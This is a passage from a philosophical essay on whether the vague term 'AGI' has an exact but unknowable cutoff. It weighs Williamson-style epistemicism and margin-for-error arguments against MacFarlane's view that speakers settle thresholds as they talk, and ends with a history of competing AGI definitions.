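Only differences in a word's meaning are relevant to vagueness. Magidor gives the example of someone who bets all her money at roulette and wins. "Rich" now applies to her, but it could easily not have, since the ball could have landed elsewhere. This has no bearing on whether "rich" is vague, because the word would have meant the same thing if she had lost. She can also know that she is rich, because she would have noticed if she had lost.

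Suppose a hardware fault could easily have spoiled a model's training and left it much weaker. The engineers can still know how good the finished model is, because a weaker model would have got worse test results. But if "AGI" had a slightly stricter meaning, the model and all its results would be exactly the same, so the engineers can't use the results to tell which of the two meanings the word has.

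Epistemicists distinguish vagueness from other kinds of ignorance by varying only what the words mean, not the thing they describe. Yli-Vakkuri considers a case in which "Tim is thin" would have been false, partly because the words meant something slightly different and partly because Tim had different measurements. Such a case may prevent someone from knowing that Tim is thin, but not in the way vagueness does. Isolating the effect of vagueness requires keeping Tim's measurements the same or, for AGI, the system's abilities.

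Vagueness needs differences in meaning for another reason. Suppose that each system has a score that measures how it compares with human experts, and that 62.3 is just enough for AGI in Mollick's sense. As long as "AGI" keeps that sense, any system with that score would be AGI, even if companies built different machines or people became better or worse at their jobs. So if 62.3 is enough for AGI, this is a necessary truth, one that could not have been false. Williamson uses the example "17 is small". If 17 is small, it is necessarily small, because numbers do not change size.

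An ordinary margin-for-error principle cannot explain why people fail to know a necessary truth. Dorr gives the form of such principles: if one knows that P, then P is true in all sufficiently similar situations. A necessary truth is true in every situation, so it always passes this test, even when somebody believes it only by guessing. The test therefore would not prevent a lucky guess that the cutoff is 62.3 from counting as knowledge.

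The sentence "a system that scores 62.3 is AGI" fails the metalinguistic test. It states a necessary truth, but if people had used "AGI" slightly more strictly, the same sentence would have stated something false. The guesser would have accepted the sentence anyway, so she does not know that it is true.

Williamson has a reason for this that does not depend on epistemicism. Somebody who believes a difficult theorem on a hunch does not know it, even though the theorem is a necessary truth. He argues that safety can explain this only if we consider cases in which the same sentence would have meant something else. He admits that mathematics is not quite like vagueness, because the differences in meaning that matter in mathematics are usually much larger and speakers would notice them. So the example from mathematics supports taking differences of meaning into account, but it does not show that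 differences too small to notice also prevent knowledge.

Statements about the word "AGI" are less of a problem. "The word 'AGI' applies to systems that score 62.3" is not a necessary truth, because it would have been false if people had used the word differently. Williamson notes that a change in how people use "bald" changes the meaning of "Jack is bald", but changes the facts that "the sentence 'Jack is bald' is true" describes. An ordinary margin for error is therefore enough to prevent anyone from knowing such a statement about "AGI" by guessing.

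Dorr is wary of the metalinguistic version because it seems to treat a belief as a kind of silent assertion that could have stayed the same while its content changed. One could avoid this by requiring instead that the mechanism that produced the belief could not easily have produced a false one. Other critics doubt that knowledge always requires margins. For example, Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, objects that the argument for them fails when the quantity in question could not easily have been different.

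### Why nobody could identify the first AGI

Given metalinguistic safety, one can prove that nobody could know which system in the series is the first AGI. A(k) again stands for "system k is AGI", and K stands for "somebody knows that".

Suppose that usage could easily have been slightly stricter, so that the cutoff came one system later in the series. "AGI" would then have had a slightly different meaning, AGI*. A system is AGI* exactly when the system before it is AGI:

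$$A^*(k) \leftrightarrow A(k-1)$$

If somebody knows that system k is AGI, metalinguistic safety requires that her sentence would still have been true with this other meaning:

$$K\,A(k) \rightarrow A^*(k)$$

Together, these two lines give a margin-for-error principle:

$$K\,A(k) \rightarrow A(k-1)$$

So people can know that a system is AGI only if the system before it is AGI too. Domosławski applies the same reasoning to a row of men, each one millimetre taller than the man before. The proof for AGI takes four steps:

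1. Suppose somebody knows that system k is the first AGI. Then she knows that system k is AGI, and she knows that system k − 1 is not.
2. Because she knows that system k is AGI, the margin-for-error principle implies that system k − 1 is AGI.
3. Because she knows that system k − 1 is not AGI, it is not AGI, since people can only know what is true.
4. Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other, so nobody knows that system k is the first AGI.

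The proof applies to any system k, so nobody can know of any system that it is the first AGI. This holds however well people have tested the systems. Likewise, everyone may know the exact height of each man in the row, and still nobody knows who is the first tall one.

The proof assumes only that the cutoff could easily have been one system later. One place is a tiny distance in a series of a million systems, so the actual margin probably covers many systems.

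People can still know a great deal about AGI. They can know that the 2019 language model is not AGI and that the last system in the series is, since both statements would have been true on any meaning the word could easily have had. Litland and Yli-Vakkuri give the example of New College, which is in Oxford wherever exactly the city's boundary runs. For the same reason, people can know that if a system is AGI, so is any system better at everything. They can even know that some system in the series is the first AGI, because there would have been one wherever the cutoff fell.

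People may understand the word "AGI" even if they cannot know its cutoff. Domosławski, following Williamson, makes this argument about the word "bald". English speakers know that "bald" means bald, and that a man with less hair than a bald man is bald too. Nobody could teach them more about what the word means, in the way that a native speaker could teach a learner. They understand the word even though they cannot convert it into a number of hairs.

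Even when two vague words have exactly the same meaning, people may be unable to know that they apply to the same things. Williamson's example is "furze" and "gorse", two names for one shrub. Suppose they mean exactly the same. Both are slightly vague, since it is unclear exactly when the plant first evolved. People learn the words separately and could easily have used one a little more generously, so that it covered slightly earlier plants. Speakers cannot tell that this has not happened. So it is definite that all furze is furze, but it does not seem definite that all furze is gorse, even though the two sentences mean the same. Similarly, if "AGI" and "human-level AI" came to have exactly the same meaning, people might still be unable to know that the first AGI was also the first human-level AI.

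### An invented example

The proof shows that the cutoff is unknowable, but it doesn't show how many cases near the cutoff are unknowable too. That depends on how far the cutoff could easily have shifted if people had used the term "AGI" differently, which nobody has measured. The following numbers are invented.

Suppose the score comparing systems with human experts runs from 0 to 100, and usage sets the cutoff at 62.3, so a system is AGI only if it scores at least 62.3, and any system that does is AGI. Suppose also that usage could easily have set the cutoff anywhere from 58.3 to 66.3.

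A system that scores 64 is then AGI, but nobody can know that it is. The cutoff could easily have been 65, and people who called the system AGI would then have been wrong. To be knowably AGI, a system must score at least 66.3, so that it counts as AGI wherever the cutoff could easily have been. Likewise, people can know that a system is not AGI only if it scores below 58.3. With s for the score, c for the cutoff and m for the margin, and with A(s) now standing for "a system that scores s is AGI", the two conditions are:

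$$K\,A(s) \rightarrow s \geq c + m$$

$$K\,\neg A(s) \rightarrow s < c - m$$

| Score | Is the system AGI? | Does vagueness allow anyone to know? |
|---|---|---|
| below 58.3 | no | yes |
| 58.3 to just under 62.3 | no | no |
| 62.3 to just under 66.3 | yes | no |
| 66.3 and above | yes | yes |

These are necessary conditions. A system may score 80 without anyone knowing that it is AGI, because nobody has tested it properly. More tests could remove this ignorance, which is not due to vagueness.

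The band of unknowable cases is 8 points wide. If the best system improves steadily by 8 points a year, it takes a year to cross the band. In general, when progress is v points a year, the unknowable period lasts

$$T = \frac{2m}{v}$$

years. At twice the speed, 16 points a year, it lasts six months. Faster progress does not make the band any narrower, so just as many scores are borderline. The field simply spends less time among them.

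Suppose that the best system scores 58.3 on 1 January and that the top score rises by 8 points a year. From that day, nobody can know whether AGI exists. The best system reaches the cutoff around 1 July, but people can't know that AGI exists until the following 1 January, when the top score is 66.3.

They still cannot know exactly when AGI arrived. The systems from the year before are still borderline, because their scores have not changed. After that year, people can know that there is AGI and that it arrived at some point during the year, but they will never know in which month, assuming that they go on asking with the same meaning. Brockman's prediction that people will one day date AGI to "about this time" could therefore turn out to be knowable, whereas a claim naming the exact model might not be.

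The same limit applies to knowledge of the cutoff. People can know that it lies between 50 and 75, because that would have been true wherever usage could easily have put it. They cannot know that it lies between 60 and 65, although it does, because it could easily have been 59 or 66. Any range they can know contains the cutoff must include everything from 58.3 to 66.3, so it must be at least 8 points wide.

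All this assumes steady progress. If one company's model scores 57 and the next model anyone builds scores 67, no model falls within the band. People can then know that the earlier model is not AGI and the later one is, so they can know which model is the first AGI. This does not conflict with the proof, which applies to a series whose steps are smaller than the margin. The unknowable cutoff would still exist, but no finished model would be too close to it for people to know whether the model is AGI.

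### Knowing that one knows

Suppose a company's best model scores 68. That is above 66.3, so people at the company may know that the model is AGI. But they cannot know whether they know this or merely believe it.

Usage could easily have put the cutoff at 66.3. With the same margin of 4 points, people could then have known that a model was AGI only if it scored at least 70.3. The company's model, which scored 68, would still have been AGI, but nobody could have known that. Anyone who said "we know that this model is AGI" would have said something false, and the people at the company could not have noticed the difference. So although they may know that their model is AGI, their belief that they know it is not safe. To know that they know, they need a model that scores at least 70.3.

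Knowing that something is so therefore does not guarantee knowing that one knows it. Many philosophers have found the opposite view attractive, that whoever knows something is thereby able to know that she knows it. They call this the KK principle, after the two Ks in its symbolic form:

$$K P \rightarrow K K P$$

Margins for error rule it out because each further "knows" needs a margin of its own. Knowing that a system is AGI requires a score 4 points above the cutoff, knowing that one knows requires 8, and each additional level adds 4 more:

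$$K^n A(s) \rightarrow s \geq 62.3 + 4n$$

where Kⁿ means n repetitions of "somebody knows that". The same thing happens below the cutoff. People can know that a system is not AGI if it scores below 58.3, but they can know that they know it only below 54.3. In the steady progress described earlier, the best system reaches 70.3 about six months after people first become able to know that it is AGI. For those six months, someone at the company could be right to announce AGI, and even know that she was right, without being able to know that her announcement was anything more than a confident opinion.

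A system with a perfect score of 100 is as clear a case of AGI as the example allows. Yet even then, under the formula, people can know that they know that it is AGI, and so on, only up to nine levels. Nine levels of knowledge require a score of 98.3, and ten would require 102.3, which no system can have.

The philosopher Mario Gómez-Torrente raised this difficulty for baldness, as Domosławski recounts. It seems to follow from the meaning of "bald" that a man with no hairs is bald. People can hardly be wrong about this, so it seems that they should be able to add "I know that" as many times as they like. Williamson replied that even if it follows from the meaning of "bald" that such a man is bald, it does not follow that anybody knows this. "She knows that he is bald" is also a statement about her, so it can be false when "he is bald" is true. The reply seems right. The intuition that there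 is no limit to this repetition also loses much of its force after the first few levels, because hardly anybody can keep track of what nine levels of "I know that" would mean.

The margin of 4 points is no easier to know than the cutoff. It is how far usage "could easily" have moved the cutoff, and "easily" is a vague word. *Can Vagueness Cut Out At Any Order?*, a critique of one of Williamson's arguments about vague words, develops this point. A close case must be sufficiently similar to the actual one, and "sufficiently similar" also has borderline cases. If epistemicists are right about vague words in general, some exact degree of similarity suffices, but people cannot know what it is.

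"Know" is vague too, and it could easily have had a slightly stricter meaning. The figure of 70.3 doesn't account for this, because it assumes that only the meaning of "AGI" could easily have been different. Suppose that on the stricter meaning, knowledge required a margin of 5 points instead of 4. If the cutoff had also been 66.3, then "we know that this model is AGI" would have been false of any model that scored below 71.3. A model would then need to score at least 71.3, not 70.3, for people to know that they know it is AGI.

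The start and end of the unknowable period cannot be known either, for the same reasons. Repeating the four-step proof with "knowably AGI" in place of "AGI" shows that nobody can know which system is the first that is knowably AGI. In the example, the period lasts from one 1 January to the next, but the people living through it could not know either date.

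## The opposing view that speakers set the standard as they talk

MacFarlane thinks speakers leave open where a vague word starts to apply and settle it as they talk, to the extent they settle it at all. On this view, people who argue about whether Astra is AGI may be deciding what to count as AGI, and their disagreement need not involve an exact threshold that they don't know. His own examples are adjectives such as "large" and "tall", so the applications to AGI are again adaptations.

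### Why a hidden threshold would do no work

The argument starts from the philosopher Paul Grice's observation that when you assert something, you want your hearers to recognise what you are trying to tell them. If you gasp at some news so that your boss will think you had not heard it before, you do not *mean* by the gasp that you had not heard it, because you want to hide your intention from him.

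MacFarlane combines this with the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's account of conversation, in which speakers share a list of assumptions called the common ground. To assert something is to propose an addition to the list. Everyone has to know what the proposed addition is, or each person would add something different and the list would no longer be shared.

He also relies on the flexibility of vague words. In MacFarlane's *Vagueness as Indecision*, eleven apples lie on a table, from 52 to 92 millimetres across. If you ask for "the large one", you will get the 92-millimetre apple, and if you ask for "the four large ones", you will get every apple from 83 millimetres up. Both requests are good English, and in both "large" means large compared with these eleven apples. So the word and the comparison group together do not settle where "large" begins, and the speaker has a good deal of say in it.

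Put together, the argument runs:

1. When people assert something, they intend their hearers to recognise what they are asserting.
2. Where "large" begins can vary from one conversation to the next, depending on what the speaker wants to do with the word.
3. Speakers hardly ever have an exact threshold in mind, so they cannot intend their hearers to recognise one.
4. An exact threshold is therefore no part of what they assert.

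A speaker may be firm that apples over 85 millimetres are large and apples under 70 are not, but undecided about the rest. Her hearers still understand her perfectly well. MacFarlane concludes that a threshold hidden from everyone in the conversation would add nothing to any theory of meaning. Degrees of truth would not help, because coordinating on a degree of truth for every size is harder than coordinating on a single threshold.

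When Huang wrote that AGI had arrived, he presumably wanted his readers to understand him. They could not have worked out from his post how many tasks a system must master, or how well, and nothing suggests that he had a figure in mind. An epistemicist has to say that there was still an exact figure if he was using "AGI" in a definite sense.

### What speakers share instead

Although people rarely agree on a threshold, they often agree on limits to where it could be. Once someone calls the 84-millimetre apple large and nobody objects, every apple at least that big counts as large for the rest of the conversation. The speaker may still call the 83-millimetre apple large or not large.

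MacFarlane imagines a new worker in an apple-sorting plant, where a grid on the conveyor belt shows the size of every apple. "That's a large one," says the supervisor. The worker can already see how big the apple is, so her remark teaches him only how to sort. She is in effect proposing a plan for how the two of them will use "large", and he adopts it by going along with her.

Usually people are unsure of the facts and undecided about the word at the same time. Suppose a group has agreed to count any system that scores 70 or more as AGI, and no system that scores 50 or less. Suppose also that they know only that Astra scores somewhere between 65 and 75. (These numbers are invented.) Write s for Astra's score and t for the threshold. The combinations still open to the group are

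$$\{(s,t) : 65 \le s \le 75,\ 50 < t \le 70\}$$

Now somebody says "Astra is AGI", and the others accept it. They strike out every combination in which Astra's score falls short of the threshold, which leaves

$$\{(s,t) : 65 \le s \le 75,\ 50 < t \le 70,\ s \ge t\}$$

The group has now ruled out a score of 66 combined with a threshold of 69. It still allows a score of 66 with a threshold of 60, or a score of 74 with a threshold of 69. It has not ruled out any score or any threshold on its own. But if tests later show that Astra scores 66, the group is committed to a threshold no higher than 66. If it instead sets the threshold at 70, it is committed to thinking that Astra scores at least 70.

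This explains why it can be hard to tell whether a claim like Huang's is about the machine or about the word. The claim constrains both at once, and people who accept it may find out only later whether they have to revise their view of the machine or their understanding of the word. This also explains Marcus's complaint that there was "no evidence and no definitions". Without evidence, the machine's score could be almost anything, and without a definition, so could the threshold, so a reader who accepts the claim commits to very little.

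An epistemicist would say that one of the remaining thresholds is the real one and that the group doesn't know which, whereas MacFarlane thinks there is no real one. If the group eventually had to classify every system and so settled on a threshold of 64, on his view they would be choosing it rather than discovering the threshold they had been using all along.

MacFarlane thinks not knowing where a boundary lies can be harmless. For example, if everybody agreed that anything at least as capable as Astra counts as AGI, there would be a line, but nobody could say exactly where it was until somebody had tested Astra thoroughly. But he objects to boundaries that would stay unknown even if people knew everything about the speakers' intentions, what they had said and the things they were talking about. The epistemicist's cutoff is like that, and so, as explained earlier, are the boundaries in most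 rival theories.

The sorites needs a different explanation on this view. MacFarlane thinks the claim that one millimetre never matters seems true because people hardly ever have a reason to draw the line at one particular millimetre. He compares choosing a threshold to the work of a college admissions office, where the staff begin with the obvious acceptances and rejections. If somebody proposed an exact cutoff in grades and test scores on the first morning, the others would refuse, because they may want between 90 and 100 students and have not yet seen where the applicants cluster. The meaning of "admitted" allows the proposal, but it is a bad idea at that stage. Similarly, speakers can draw an exact line when they have a reason to, and the supervisor in the plant might sensibly announce that 84 millimetres is large and 83 is medium.

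People who resist an exact threshold for AGI may likewise want to see what the systems are like before they commit themselves. This explanation seems at least as natural as the idea that they sense a threshold they cannot find.

One difficulty is that speakers' freedom has limits. In the group of eleven, nobody could call ten of the apples large and only the smallest not large without some special reason. So there seems to be a smallest apple that a competent speaker could call large, and nobody knows which it is. MacFarlane could answer that "competent" is also vague, so its use is partly up to us too. That is consistent, but then his theory describes the limits of our freedom using words like "competent", whose meaning we have yet to settle.

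### Arguing about how to use a word

Speakers may make competing proposals about how to use a word. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, call this kind of dispute a metalinguistic negotiation. Each speaker uses the word in the ordinary way, and by doing so advocates a view of how people ought to use it.

This view builds on an example from the linguist Chris Barker. At a party, a newcomer asks what counts as tall in this country, and the host answers, "Feynman is tall." The newcomer can already see how tall the physicist Richard Feynman is, so the answer conveys only the local standard. If another guest objected, the guest and the host might be disagreeing about the fact of how people there use "tall".

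Plunkett and Sundell think there is no such fact to appeal to in another example. Oscar and Callie have both tasted a chili and agree about how hot it is, but Oscar says it is spicy and Callie says it isn't. Each says something true by their own standard. They still disagree, because Oscar wants the kitchen to use a standard on which the chili is spicy and Callie does not. The argument matters because cooks who have called a chili spicy tend to stop adding spice. The same can happen with nouns. Two people who know every race the horse Secretariat won may still argue about whether he was an athlete.

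Much depends on whether people call a system "AGI". Someone who thinks governments should step in once AGI exists has a reason to care whether people call Astra AGI, even if she knows every test result, and so does someone who sells processors.

Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, objects that such negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. The case of AGI gives this objection some support. Two people could agree to call Astra AGI and still disagree about whether anyone should be allowed to release it. They could also disagree about that without ever using the term "AGI".

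An epistemicist can accept most of this. She will deny that Oscar and Callie mean different things by "spicy", because she thinks the whole community's usage fixes one meaning for both of them, and that one of them is mistaken. But they may still want to change how people use the word, and if they succeed, the cutoff will move with usage. So haggling over a standard does not show that there wasn't one already.

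### Banning the word

Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, offers a way to find out how much of a dispute is about a word. He counts a dispute as verbal when the parties seem to disagree about some subject only because they disagree about what a word means. His opening example comes from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving to keep the trunk between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means being north, east, south and then west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Once people distinguish these two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

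Often nobody can spell out the meanings that neatly, so Chalmers suggests banning the word and its synonyms and asking the parties what they still disagree about. People who dispute whether a defendant is a murderer can usually carry on by arguing over whether he stabbed the victim, but people who dispute whether Pluto is a planet may have nothing more to say. They might still disagree about who has the authority to define "planet", but that doesn't count, because it affects the original dispute only through the word.

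Chen and colleagues' exchange with their critics Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus over the *Nature* essay is a good test case. Suppose neither side may use "AGI", "general intelligence" or "human-level intelligence".

The critics' first objection, that high test scores may come from processes with little flexibility, still stands almost unchanged. Someone who argues from benchmark results presumably expects good performance to carry over to new problems better than the critics expect it to. Researchers can test this by giving the models unfamiliar kinds of problems, and both sides can describe the results without the banned words.

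Their second objection was that Chen and colleagues had weakened the word "AGI". Nobody can state this objection without using the word. A historical question remains about how researchers used the term, as does a practical one about which standard deserves the name, but neither is about what the machines can do. So the exchange was partly verbal, and more experiments could settle the rest.

For disputes of the form "What is X?", Chalmers has a quicker version that replaces the word with numbered terms. AGI₁ could be the broad but possibly clumsy ability that Agüera y Arcas has in mind, and AGI₂ the superior learning and reasoning that Bach requires. If both men would say that the first large language models had AGI₁ but lacked AGI₂, they agree about the models. They might still disagree about which ability matters more, and they could argue about that directly.

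The method has an exception. If a language had only one moral word, "good", people who could not use it might be unable to express a real moral disagreement. Chalmers thinks such cases are rare in English, and "AGI" is unlikely to be one of them, since there are many other words for what computers can do.

These results concern ambiguity as much as vagueness, but Chalmers also considers a purely vague case on the epistemicist's terms. Two epistemicists know exactly how tall somebody is but disagree about whether he is tall. They mean the same thing by "tall", and there is a fact about whether he is, so one of them is right. Chalmers still calls the dispute verbal in a broad sense, because they agree about everything else and their argument is pointless in the same way as the squirrel dispute.

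Two engineers might both use Mollick's definition, have seen every test result, and still disagree about a borderline system. Without the word "AGI", they may argue about whether the system is as good as "most experts". If they can't use "most" or "expert" either, they can only recite results on which they agree. MacFarlane would say that they had to make a decision, not discover a fact, while an epistemicist would say that one of them was right. Since both would expect the engineers to run out of things to say, the method cannot decide between the two theories. It does suggest that knowing the exact cutoff would tell the engineers nothing new about what the system can do. The cutoff might still matter for other reasons, as Chalmers allows for laws and contracts, where people have attached consequences to a word.

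### What it would be to find the cutoff

The engineers' silence is close to what bothered Wright, who complained that we have no clear conception of what it would be to locate the cutoff of a vague word. Suppose a row of canes runs from less than five and a half feet to more than six and a half, each a sixteenth of an inch longer than the one before. Nobody can tell by eye which is the last cane shorter than six feet, but everybody knows they could find out with a tape measure. With "tall", we already have the measurements and still cannot say where tall begins. If engineers had every score for every system, it would be just as hard to think of anything they could do that would count as checking whether AGI begins at 62.3 or 62.4.

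Wright inferred that margins for error explain at most why our usual methods fail, not why no other method could succeed. An epistemicist can reply that the unknown lies in how people use the word, so no further test of the system would help. Wright anticipated this kind of reply and asked why people could not find out which property a word stands for. If the reply is right, one would have to study usage to find the cutoff, but since nobody knows how usage fixes a cutoff, it is still unclear how to do that.

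Another of Wright's objections has a better answer. He pointed out that we often cannot rule out a particular cutoff, and that a proof that nobody can know the true cutoff does not explain why. The idea that usage could easily have been different explains it. If the cutoff is 62.3 but could easily have been 64, somebody who says it isn't 64 is right only by luck.

Wright's most basic complaint was that epistemicists have no account of what ties a vague word to one exact property. He argues that the example of "water" doesn't help them, because people who used that word meant to leave room for a discovery about what the stuff was, whereas nobody who says "stand roughly here" means to leave room for a discovery about where "roughly here" ends. The speaker doesn't want to be exact, but on the epistemicist's view she has only exchanged one exact instruction for another whose limits she cannot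 know. Someone could perhaps use "AGI" like "water", for whatever ability scientists later find behind human intelligence. Mollick's definition leaves no obvious place for such a discovery, because it compares performance on tasks.

People also leave things open on purpose. Williamson discusses the invented word "dommal", which is stipulated to apply to all dogs and to nothing that is not a mammal. Since the rule gives no ground for calling a cat a dommal, he is content to say that cats are not dommals. Wright compares this to a committee that decides that Jones will get an interview and that nobody without a doctorate will, and then adjourns. Surely it does not follow that Dr Smith, who has a doctorate, will miss out. The comparison is a little unfair, because the committee will meet again, and until it does Smith is not on the list. But it captures many people's feeling that borderline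 cases have yet to be settled.

Wright's own account of vagueness begins with disagreement. Two people look at a patch of colour between red and orange. The light is good, their eyesight is fine and they both understand the words, but one calls it red and the other does not. Neither made a mistake in forming her opinion. Wright thinks the possibility of such blameless conflict is the essence of vagueness. He also admits that an epistemicist can agree with all of this and add that one of the two opinions is wrong. This added claim doesn't help us understand the conflict, so the case for it has to come from elsewhere, such as the arguments for bivalence.

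### How people treat borderline cases

MacFarlane thinks that people don't talk about borderline cases as they talk about unknown facts, though one might expect them to if borderline cases involved unknown facts. If we know the exact size of an apple in the middle of the group, it would be odd to say "it might be large" or "I can't tell whether it's large". We would more naturally say "we could count it as large" or "I can't decide whether to count it as large". But when we compare the apple with a baseball whose exact size we don't know, "the apple might be as large as that baseball" sounds fine, and "we could count it as being as large as that baseball" sounds strange.

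People talk about AGI partly as something to decide and partly as something to find out. Brockman's remark that it would be reasonable to call Astra the first AGI is worded as a decision. Knoop's "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet" is worded as a bit of both. Neither remark is much use as evidence for either theory, because people don't know what Astra can do and would express doubt whichever theory was right. Experiments can remove that kind of ignorance by using a word like "tall" and telling or showing people the heights.

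Bonini, Osherson, Viale and Williamson (the epistemicist) put questions of this kind to Italian university students for *On the Psychology of Vague Predicates* (1999). Some students gave the smallest height that makes it true to say that a man is tall, and their average was about 178 centimetres. Others gave the greatest height that makes it false, and their average was about 167. The two averages should have been close if the students had believed in a sharp line and thought they knew where it was.

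Bonini and colleagues suggested that the gap of 11 centimetres arose because people think of "tall" as having a sharp boundary but are unsure where it is. They answer cautiously, since it seems worse to say something false than to leave out something true. The researchers preferred this explanation to the alternative that the students thought men of those heights were neither tall nor not tall. In support, they found similar gaps when they asked about a line that certainly exists but that the students did not know, such as the average height of Italian men.

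The comparison shows that ignorance can produce such a gap, but not that it produced this one. Somebody who had not decided what to count as tall would also name only the heights she was happy with. The questions also asked for a smallest or a greatest height, which encouraged the students to think in terms of a dividing line.

Alxatib and Pelletier (2011), in *The Psychology of Vagueness*, gave people a chance to say that they did not know. They showed 76 participants a picture of five men in a police line-up, from 5 feet 4 inches to 6 feet 6, and asked whether various statements about each man were true or false. A third possible answer was "can't tell". The man in the middle of the range was 5 feet 11, or about 180 centimetres, and the answers about him were:

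| Statement | True | False | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is tall | 46.1% | 44.7% | 9.2% |
| He is not tall | 25.0% | 67.1% | 7.9% |
| He is tall and not tall | 44.7% | 40.8% | 14.5% |
| He is neither tall nor not tall | 53.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% |

Only seven of the 76 participants said that they couldn't tell whether he was tall. This counts against the suggestion that people regard a borderline case as an unknown fact, though people answering questionnaires often prefer guessing to admitting ignorance. The participants were also more willing to reject a statement than to accept its opposite. Two thirds of them called "he is not tall" false, but fewer than half called "he is tall" true.

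The last two rows are the strangest. Nearly half the participants accepted that the man was both tall and not tall, which looks like a contradiction, and more than half accepted that he was neither. Epistemicists hold that both statements are false of everybody, but so do supervaluationists. MacFarlane's theory gives no reason to accept them either, because wherever a group puts the threshold, the man is on one side of it. Perhaps the participants meant that he was tall compared with some of the others and not with the rest, or that he was of middling height. The experiment used only one word and one picture, and the picture included four other men, which made such comparisons easy.

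Neither experiment could refute epistemicism, because it is a theory about what makes statements true, not about what people believe. People might be wrong to treat borderline cases as matters for decision. But epistemicists who defend bivalence by appealing to common sense can't expect much support from what people commonly think about borderline cases.

### Grasping a threshold without knowing where it lies

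MacFarlane himself sets out the epistemicist's best answer to the argument about hidden thresholds. I can understand the statement that the Willis Tower is taller than the Empire State Building without knowing the height of either. I know which height the Willis Tower is being compared with, because I can describe it as the height of the Empire State Building. Similarly, a hearer can take "Astra is AGI" to mean that Astra reaches the threshold for AGI, wherever that may be. The speaker and the hearer share this description, so the hearer can recognise what the speaker is asserting even though neither could put a number on the threshold.

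MacFarlane agrees that this would work for a word with one fixed threshold. But the threshold for a word like "large" varies between conversations, so the description has to pick out the right one for this conversation. "The threshold the speaker has in mind" fails because she has none in mind. "The threshold that applies in this conversation" fails too. If I say "that's a nice one" and give you no clue what I am talking about, you can describe it as the thing I am referring to, but you have not understood me. Besides, if the speaker could call the next apple either large or not large without misusing the word, it is hard to see what would make either choice wrong.

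How strongly this applies to AGI depends on whether "AGI" is as flexible as "large". It may be even more flexible in a post like Huang's, which offers no definition. A speaker who adopts Mollick's definition gives up some of that flexibility. She may let its words, such as "expert" and "most", mean whatever they mean in English. She can then describe the threshold as the one that English usage sets for this definition, without mentioning her own intentions or the conversation she is having. MacFarlane could reply that "expert" and "most" are flexible too, and that a hospital and a software company would apply them differently. Her description picks out a threshold only if usage, despite this variety, settles on a single one.

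## Whether usage picks out a single cutoff

People have never agreed closely on how to use "AGI", and even the early definitions set different requirements for a machine. This makes it harder to believe that usage picks out a single cutoff for "AGI" than for a word everyone uses in roughly the same way.

### How the word changed

In a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, Mark Gubrud used "artificial general intelligence" for AI that would rival or surpass the human brain. The term caught on only after 2002, when Ben Goertzel needed a title for a book about AI that could do more than one narrow job. jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, a history of the term, credits Goertzel and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, with coining it. Goertzel meant AI that could learn to solve unfamiliar problems and had a "reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control".

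In 2008 Legg and Marcus Hutter described intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They left out self-understanding because a machine might be intelligent without human mental processes. Nils Nilsson, an AI pioneer, preferred the term "human-level AI" and proposed measuring progress by the share of ordinary human jobs that machines could do acceptably. The definition in OpenAI's 2018 charter again included autonomy, but otherwise required only success at economically valuable work. The company's agreement with Microsoft reportedly went further, tying AGI to systems that could earn $100 billion in profits.

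Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" grades systems by how well they perform and over how wide a range of tasks, and does not require autonomy. According to Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, it placed the leading language models of its time at the first level, "Emerging AGI". A higher level, "Competent AGI", matches what most people had meant by AGI, and no public system had reached it. In 2025, 33 researchers defined AGI as matching the cognitive versatility of a well-educated adult, and tested for it with a battery based on a psychological theory of human abilities. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, instead judges systems by how efficiently they learn new skills, so success at familiar tasks counts for little.

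According to jasmi.news, definitions of AGI have shifted over the decades from inner qualities towards what people can measure and achieve. Chollet is among those who have resisted this shift.

A system can easily count as AGI under one of these definitions but not another. For example, a system that does every cognitive task as well as a skilled adult, but only when told to, is AGI by DeepMind's standard but not by Goertzel's, which requires autonomous self-control.

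Aguilera Briones, a business researcher, compared the verdicts of several kinds of definition on a single claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks:

| What the definition looks at | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | yes |
| Place on a scale of capability levels | no |
| Profile on psychological tests | no |
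| Efficiency at learning new skills | no |
| Economic value of the work | undecided without evidence that the systems replace workers |
| Nothing, because "AGI" is not fit for yes-or-no verdicts | no verdict |

He chose and scored the definitions himself, and his evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so a fresh comparison might give different results. In 2025 the best entry in Chollet's competition solved only 24% of the private ARC puzzles. In the newer ARC games, Astra needed on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than human players, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. A strong enough system would satisfy every definition that allows a verdict. But the definitions would still give different verdicts on weaker systems, so they would put the start of AGI at different points.

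### Whose cutoff?

According to *Can Vagueness Cut Out At Any Order?*, Williamson holds that our use of a vague word fixes one correct, exact interpretation. If this holds for "AGI" as the general public uses it, the word has one meaning, so Agüera y Arcas and Bach are not talking past each other, and at least one of them has misunderstood it.

It is hard to believe that usage picks out a single cutoff for AGI. People's judgements of who is tall cluster around one range of heights, so it is at least natural to look for a cutoff there, but their judgements about AGI cluster in several places. A compromise between criteria such as learning efficiency and economic value would give the term a meaning that nobody has had in mind. Deferring to experts does not help, because they disagree as much as everyone else.

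In *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication*, Endicott (1997) gives a more general reason for doubt. He suggests that if a community's usage fixes a boundary, we can think of the boundary as a collective choice. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options can meet a few conditions that seem reasonable. Endicott concludes that a boundary chosen collectively could not have a precise location.

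He does not discuss AGI, but an invented example shows how the problem could arise. Suppose three equally large groups rank three possible meanings of the word:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | tasks | jobs | learning |
| Investors | jobs | learning | tasks |
| Psychologists | learning | tasks | jobs |

Two of the three groups prefer "tasks" to "jobs", two prefer "jobs" to "learning", and two prefer "learning" to "tasks". So for each meaning, there is another that a majority prefers.

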